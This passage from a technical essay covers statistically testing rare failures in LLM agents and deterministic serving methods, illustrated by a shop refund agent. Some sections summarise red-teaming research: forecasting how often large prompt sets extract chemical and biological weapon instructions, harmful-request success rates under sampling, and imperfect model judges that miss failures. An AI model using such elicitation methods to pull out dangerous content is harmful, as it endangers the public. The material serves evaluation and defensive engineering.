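Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their own argument. If *R* is the time it takes to test one input and *P* is the permitted chance of failure during a mission, the expected test time is about *RKt*/*P*. A system that receives few inputs needs fewer tests, and if each test is quick, the total can be manageable. With a tenth of a second per test and a target of one in a billion for ten hours, they obtained these figures:

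| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They thought the exception had little practical value, because slow systems usually take longer to test and somebody must check each answer. They also assumed that nobody could afford more than about ten copies of a fault-tolerant computer.

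Copies of a language model are much easier to obtain. Suppose the shop wants to show that bad refunds occur in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean runs. At a minute each, the runs would take one copy of the agent about 208 days, but 1,000 copies working in parallel could finish in five hours. At the three cents a run that *AgentAssay* reports for its short tasks, the runs would cost about $9,000. For complex agents at $5 to $15 a run, they would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. The shop can therefore realistically meet its target, at least for a simple agent.

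A target of one in a billion, however, would require three billion clean conversations. Running them on 1,000 copies of the model would take almost six years and cost $90 million, even at three cents per conversation. By then the provider would have replaced the model. The old limit therefore still applies in full to any failure so harmful that it must practically never happen.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible. With that much testing, doubts about the test oracle and the software that runs the tests limit what a team can claim, rather than the number of runs. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, such as the one in 10,000 that other writers had attributed to them. How much a team can claim depends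 on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence it needs.

The oracle for a language model is often another language model, which can make mistakes too. If this judge wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 runs, and a person must read them all before the team can call the record clean. A judge that misses real failures does more damage. If it misses half of them, 300,000 runs without a detected failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 50,000.

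Combining components can produce a very low failure rate if their mistakes are independent. For example, an agent with a 1% failure rate and a checking model that misses 1% of failures would together let a bad refund through once in 10,000 conversations. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence did not hold for conventional programs that separate teams had written to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

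The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose 1% of messages are confusing, and on those the agent errs half the time and the checker would miss half of its errors. On all other messages, each goes wrong 0.5% of the time. Each component still has an overall rate of about 1%, but the chance that both go wrong on the same message is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 = 0.0025$$

or one in 400, which is 25 times the rate that independence would predict. A checker built on the same model as the agent, or on one with similar training, will probably find the same messages confusing.

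Evidence from outside the tests could in principle make up the shortfall, because a reviewer with strong grounds for trusting a design needs less testing to reach high confidence. In other branches of engineering, those grounds come from simple designs, well-understood theory and small changes to trusted products. Language models offer few such grounds. Engineers can't check a model's design by reading its weights, and a good record with earlier models is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula to development methods in which someone who starts with no knowledge of the success rate, then sees ten successes in ten attempts, should give the next attempt only an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. Even that figure generously assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

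### Forecasting behavior too rare to see

A team that can't run enough tests to see a rare failure may still be able to estimate how likely its prompts are to produce one. A single refusal looks the same whether the model had a 1% chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, but the underlying probabilities contain information about prompts the team hasn't tried.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a method. They call the chance that a given prompt produces a behavior its elicitation probability. The steps are:

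1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes, on average, to find one that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the top end follows one of a few standard shapes, and the researchers assume the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor.

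Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Taking off another quarter for each further tenfold increase gives this forecast:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

No prompt in the test set would have produced the behavior more than once in 1,000 attempts. But among 100,000 prompts, one should produce it about once in 50 attempts.

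To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making the substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. In most of the experiments, they chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling answers.

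The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the top ten, did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems.

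The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but a developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly wrong.

A specific sentence is also a poor stand-in for harmful help in general, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword that signaled harmful help. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for ordinary uses. The researchers varied the instructions that turn a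 model into, say, a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how often it would choose a power-seeking answer to multiple-choice questions.

All of this depends on the test prompts and the real ones coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. If the shop's test set has no messages about gift cards, the ten highest scores come from other messages, and the line through them carries no information about gift cards. The largest test covered only a thousandfold increase in scale, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. The researchers expect the line to extend that far, which is plausible but untested.

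A forecast gives a rate but not an example of the failure, and a developer needs examples to understand what goes wrong. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding them efficiently. The examples must show a given behavior and be responses the model would realistically produce, which excludes the contrived ones that an ordinary attack might find. Behaviors such as profanity or switching languages are defined by text patterns. No earlier training method that it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behavior appears and then trains a copy of the model on those cases. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses, the baseline needs 100,000 samples on average to find each case.

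### What official guidance asks for

Public bodies have begun to include some of these statistical ideas in their guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide for organizations that test language models, and invited comments until the end of March. According to the Princeton University researchers, the draft names the same two sources of variation as the formula above: the random sampling of answers and the choice of test questions. It treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

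The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Their argument is good when the result will guide a deployment. A team that wants only an average can often get a better estimate by adding new questions than by repeating old ones, as the example of 200 prompts showed. But asking each question only once can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, however many questions the team uses.

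The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, has built on NIST's draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators run each test item several times and report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or similar measures. It notes that answers vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as batching on the provider's side. It also recommends keeping complete logs, recording the model version, provider and settings, and checking automated judges against human ones. The guidance doesn't specify how many runs are enough. It suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk and averages for typical performance, and notes that choosing between pass@*k* and an average changes what the test measures.

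This advice does not cover the hardest cases, because the document deals mainly with tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator therefore won't learn from it what 1,000 clean refusals show about the next 100 million requests.

In Europe, the main text is a code of practice that the European Commission released on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the international network's guidance, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions carry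 over to real conditions, and the missing gift cards are one example of why they might not.

Reproducibility is harder to interpret for a model whose outputs vary. An outside evaluator who repeats a developer's test through a commercial service can't expect the same answers, and may not get the same score. The reproducibility requirement works best if it means that a repeated test should give a result within the developer's reported margin of error, so the developer would have to report one. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and only to the models, not to systems built on them. It doesn't cover the shop's support agent, so the shop would have to decide for itself how many clean conversations are enough.

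## What deterministic serving restores and what it leaves open

The shop needs so many clean conversations partly because its agent can treat the same message differently each time. Deterministic serving would remove that variation by always giving the same answer to the same prompt and settings, however busy the server was. The batch-invariant kernels that made 1,000 greedy answers identical showed this is possible. Engineers have since found several other ways, which differ mainly in how much they slow the server down.

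### Adding in a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab had to change only three kinds of operation, because only these add up long lists of numbers. They are matrix multiplication, attention (which lets each token draw on the tokens before it), and a rescaling step called RMSNorm. For RMSNorm, a single core can compute the whole sum for each request, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%.

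Attention is harder. When the model generates one token after a long text, a single core would take too long, so the kernel has to split the sum across cores. Kernels usually set the number of parts according to the load, and might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The lab fixed the size of the parts instead, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load. The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens as one sequence. If each block holds 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones fill five blocks when handled separately but four when handled together, which changes the order of addition.

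The lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from an 8-billion-parameter model. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, took 26 seconds with its default settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than the default. The lab had not tried hard to make the deterministic versions fast.

A server that works this way slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SGLang, another open-source serving program. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

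The newest design avoids most of this slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast kernels are already batch invariant once chosen. Outputs vary because the server chooses the kernel and its settings according to the batch. Detent traces how these choices depend on the batch, finds the fewest values it must fix to remove that dependence, and tunes those values to the expected traffic. On two models spread over four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

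The guarantee lasts only while the fixed values stay the same, so a tester should treat retuning as a new version of the server. Values tuned for one kind of traffic can also make another kind take up to 4.17 times as long.

### Checking tokens and redoing the wrong ones

LLM-42 lets the server use its fast, batch-dependent kernels and corrects the results afterward:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests, so the first token is repeatable.
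2. It generates the next tokens in the ordinary way, as candidates.
3. After a fixed number of candidates, say 64, it recomputes them all in one pass that always has the same shape. The same shape means the same order of addition, so this pass is repeatable.
4. It keeps the candidates up to the first mismatch, puts the recomputed token there, discards the rest and continues.
5. It also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the checking pass, since small differences there could change later tokens.

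The user sees only tokens that have been through step 4. The check covers only the arithmetic, so an unjustified refund passes if the recomputation gives the same tokens.

The method works because rounding rarely changes a token. Checking tokens in larger groups takes less compute per token, but the server has to redo more of them after a mismatch. In one test, it redid about 7% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46% with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small groups from several requests together.

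LLM-42 runs its checks only on requests that need determinism. With one such request among eleven, the server produced 911 tokens a second, close to the original 931. Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the workloads tested, where it was 6% slower.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for LLM-42, which was slower than batch-invariant kernels when all requests needed determinism. The checks rejected 18% of candidate tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% from a model that uses only part of its weights for each token. In such a model, a tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different set of weights, after which the calculations differ by much more than rounding error. LLM-42 therefore looks best suited to services where few requests need repeatable answers.

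### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues rely on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels give a request the same result in any position in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. If *F*ₙ is a kernel for batches of size *n*, *X* is the batch and *P* is any reordering of it, then

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

CORUN processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. It also turns off the variable splitting in attention during generation.

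In one measurement, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CORUN. Over a range of workloads, CORUN produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But padding wastes computation when traffic is light, and with a single active request, CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded to more than 64 places. It would suit a team that runs thousands of tests overnight better than a service with a few users at a time.

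### More precise numbers and wider gaps

Two other approaches make changed tokens rarer without making the order of addition independent of the batch. One is to compute in FP32, which takes about twice the memory and computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens across 32,640 positions in their FP32 run, but that result is still compatible with a rate of one change per 11,000 positions. At that rate, about 3% of 300-token answers would contain a changed token.

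The other approach is to train the model to leave wider gaps between its two highest logits, *z*⁽¹⁾ and *z*⁽²⁾. The researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; m - (z^{(1)} - z^{(2)})\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the gap is at least *m* and grows as the gap shrinks below it. The weight *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. After training on school mathematics problems, the small Qwen model gave these results:

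| Target gap *m* | Tokens changed by batching | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% |

Widening the target gap reduced the number of changed tokens but also the number of correct answers. The benefit didn't carry over to programming tasks. This method might reduce the number of differences a team has to investigate, but a team that needs exact reruns would have to use one of the other designs.

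### Why the scheduler and cache matter too

Repeatable kernels are not enough if the rest of the server gives them different inputs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define determinism for the whole system. Fix the model, software and hardware, and take two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the sequences of logits and tokens that the server produces for them. The server is deterministic if one sequence is always the beginning of the other:

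$$V_1 \preceq V_2 \quad\text{or}\quad V_2 \preceq V_1$$

One sequence may be longer than the other because its request ran for longer, but the two must match bit for bit up to the end of the shorter one. The definition doesn't refer to batches or caches, so it covers any variation in how a server processes requests.

Qin and colleagues used it to test the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server processed a long prompt, and the use of the cache. They also compared tokens the server had just generated with the same tokens supplied in a prompt. This comparison matters for agents, which send their earlier output back to the model at each step.

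With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with an alternative attention kernel, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and supplied tokens. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons of every kind. The table counts the exact matches for Gemma, with FA3 and Triton denoting two versions of the attention kernel.

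| Server and mode | Batch (of 296) | Prompt pieces (of 90) | Generated or supplied (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM default, FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

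These are strict comparisons of entire lists of logits, and most mismatches would probably not change a token. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since a mode may promise only batch invariance. Still, a team that turns on a deterministic mode should test it with its own model and attention kernel.

The researchers built a server, Vosti, to meet their definition, with a proof in two parts. The first part, on the scheduler and cache, shows that every cached value equals the one the model would compute for the same text with an empty cache. For example, the server finds reusable text by a short numerical fingerprint, then compares the tokens themselves because two texts can share a fingerprint. It also never overwrites stored text that other requests may reuse. The second part shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever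 else is in the batch. Together, the two parts imply that a request's logits depend only on its own text.

The proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the link between the proof's two parts are correct, and that no calculation overflows. It covers one GPU and a fixed configuration, so new hardware may still change the answers. It took about 65,000 lines of proof to verify 14,000 lines of server code. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

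vLLM and SGLang are free for anyone to use, so a team that runs an open-weight model can have a deterministic mode today. Customers of the big commercial services are worse off, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees repeatable answers.

### Random answers that can be repeated

Deterministic serving can use sampling as well as greedy decoding. If the logits are the same every time, a seed fixes the sampled answer, provided that other requests can't use up or reorder the random numbers for that request. CORUN ties the random number generator's state to the request instead of its place in the batch.

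SGLang uses a function that computes random numbers from the seed. It turns a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 into a quantity called Gumbel noise, adds this to each token's scaled logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} - \ln(-\ln u_i)\right)$$

This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. For the support agent at *T* = 1, the logits for looking up, escalating and asking are 2, 1 and 0. If the seed supplies 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and the agent escalates. It will escalate every time with that seed, but only 24.5% of the time across many seeds.

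A team can therefore test the agent on one message with 300 seeds, get a fair sample of its behavior on that message, and repeat any of the 300 runs exactly.

### What becomes possible again

Exact reruns help most with rare failures. If the agent issues a bad refund in 1% of runs on a given message, about three of the 300 seeds will produce one. A developer can then reproduce the failure with one run on the right seed instead of hundreds of new ones, as long as the team also restores the database and the tools' answers. To reproduce failures that customers report, the shop must use deterministic serving in the live product, not just on a test server, and log each seed.

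Deterministic serving also makes comparing outputs meaningful again. Suppose the team reorganizes the agent's code in a way that shouldn't alter what the model receives. The team can run the old and new versions with the same seeds and require identical text. Any difference is an effect of the change, so the exact regression test works as it does for the dosing program. The same comparison can show whether a new GPU driver alters any answers in the test set. With SGLang's ordinary settings, by contrast, Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

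Testing a prompt change still requires hundreds of seeds, because even a slight shift in the probabilities can make the same draw select a different token. If the agent behaves correctly on a previously failing seed after a new instruction is added, this is hardly evidence that the instruction fixed the problem. The instruction changes the logits, so rerunning the old seed is close to making a fresh attempt, which would have succeeded 99% of the time even without it.

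### What stays open

Repeating a test with the same seed and message adds nothing about other seeds or other wordings, because determinism only concerns identical inputs.

Deterministic serving also doesn't make answers correct. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that satisfies their definition by always returning zeros and the same token. Similarly, an agent that misreads every order number will misread each one the same way on every run. Such a failure is easier to find and study, but it affects every customer who sends the message that triggers it, and an attacker who discovers a prompt that works can keep using it.

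### Does determinism hide danger?

Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a general goal and support their case with experiments that compare two ways of testing a model. The model gives one greedy answer in the "deterministic" condition and several answers at a temperature such as 0.7 in the "stochastic" condition.

One experiment used 17 models and reworded questions from standard language tests. Robustness was accuracy on the reworded questions divided by accuracy on the originals. Claude's robustness was 0.79 to 0.82 with one greedy answer and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote of ten sampled answers. In a reasoning experiment, a version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 67% of problems with its greedy answer, and at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct for 82%. In the safety experiment, harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 6% of the time with greedy decoding and 32% of the time when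 at least one of eight sampled answers was harmful. The reasoning and safety figures are simulated, according to their captions, so they are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

Even if these comparisons are accurate, they don't count against deterministic serving. They change the temperature and the number of answers together, and neither affects whether the server can reproduce an answer. A deterministic server with eight different seeds would also give the attacker eight different answers, and the team could reproduce each harmful one. The 32% also doesn't show that a sampled answer is more dangerous than a greedy one, since an average risk of 4.7% per answer could produce that figure over eight attempts.

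The argument does count against judging a model by one greedy answer when the product samples its answers. That is a real risk, because developers may be tempted to stop after one run when a test always passes. The paper's title claims that "deterministic inference kills", but Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing, so the disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. They would rather have developers aim for a stable distribution of answers and stable meaning. Seeds and repeatable serving make both easier to measure.

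Thinking Machines Lab argues for removing numerical variation wherever it appears. The lab considers it defeatist to accept a little more randomness because models are random anyway, or to loosen a unit test's tolerance when the test fails. Anthropic's erratic compiler fault supports this view, because on a server whose outputs should match to the last bit, the first mismatch would have given engineers a reason to investigate.

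The blog post *Nondeterminism's not the problem* takes a third position, that people blame nondeterminism for faults with another cause. Its example is a compiler that assigns values to the processor's registers at random. Every run would produce a different program file, but the compiler would be just as useful because each file would still do what the source code specifies. Code from a language model would need review even if the model always wrote the same code for the same prompt. According to the post, this is because a programming language has a precise meaning and a prompt doesn't. The Java specification sets out in 892 pages what a programmer may rely on, and no such document exists for a prompt.

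The post is right about correctness but goes too far when it calls determinism "completely irrelevant". The imaginary compiler's files differ in their bits, but this is harmless because a tester who runs them sees the same results each time. The support agent's variation affects the refund itself. If the compiler had a fault that corrupted one file in a hundred, its developers would want a seed so they could reproduce the fault.

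### Checks in ordinary code

The post briefly discusses using an external tool, such as the proof checker Lean, to confirm that a model's output meets a precise specification, but raises the concern that the result would be slow and expensive. For the support agent, a much simpler check helps a lot. The model can only propose a refund, and ordinary code decides whether to pay it. Suppose the code pays only if the order belongs to the customer who is logged in, the amount is at most $200, and the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid minus earlier refunds.

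The team can then verify a claim about every possible output of the model. If *y* is any text the model might write and *s* is the shop's record of the order, the claim is

$$\text{refund}(y, s) \le \min\left(200,\; \text{paid}(s) - \text{refunded}(s)\right) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ and } s$$

The proof treats the model's text as arbitrary input, just as a bank's software treats whatever a customer types. The proof uses no probabilities and remains valid if the provider changes the model, the temperature or the GPUs. MC/DC also works normally, because the tester can set every condition exactly.

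The claim holds only if the model has no other way to pay out money, such as a tool that edits the database directly. The code must take the customer's identity and the price from the shop's records, not from the model's text. It must also check and pay each refund in a single atomic step. Otherwise two conversations about the same order could both pass the check before either refund is recorded, the same kind of race condition that occurs between threads.

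Format validation gives a weaker guarantee. It can ensure that the payment code receives the name of a permitted tool and a positive number, but the number may still be wrong. A cap on total actions limits the damage from mistakes that pass every other check. If the shop allows at most $5,000 of automatic refunds a day, it can't lose more than that per day to bad ones, even if its estimate of the failure rate is wrong. The cap also means that some customers who deserve a refund will have to wait for a person to review their request.

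| Claim about the support agent | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| No refund exceeds what the customer paid | Proof or ordinary tests of the payment code |
| The agent can't open another customer's order | Ordinary tests of the permission check |
| Automatic refunds never exceed $5,000 a day | Ordinary tests, including simultaneous requests |
| Refunds go only to customers who qualify | Many sampled runs, which give a failure rate |
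| Urgent complaints reach a person | Many sampled runs |
| The agent's explanations are accurate | Many sampled runs and a judge that may make mistakes |

The first three claims are about quantities that code can read from a record. The others depend on what a message means, and the shop uses a model because nobody could write exact rules for interpreting messages. If a rule exists, such as a 30-day limit on returns, the team can move it into the code, and the claim moves to the first group.

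A team can also combine the two kinds of evidence. If 1,000 clean runs show that at most 0.3% of conversations end in a bad refund, and the code limits each refund to $200, then bad refunds should cost a shop with 10,000 conversations a day at most about $6,000 a day on average. The limit works because refunds pass through a payment system that can refuse them. When the harm lies in the text itself, as with dangerous medical advice, the only remaining check is to judge what the text means. If another model makes that judgment, the team has to estimate that model's failure rate as well.
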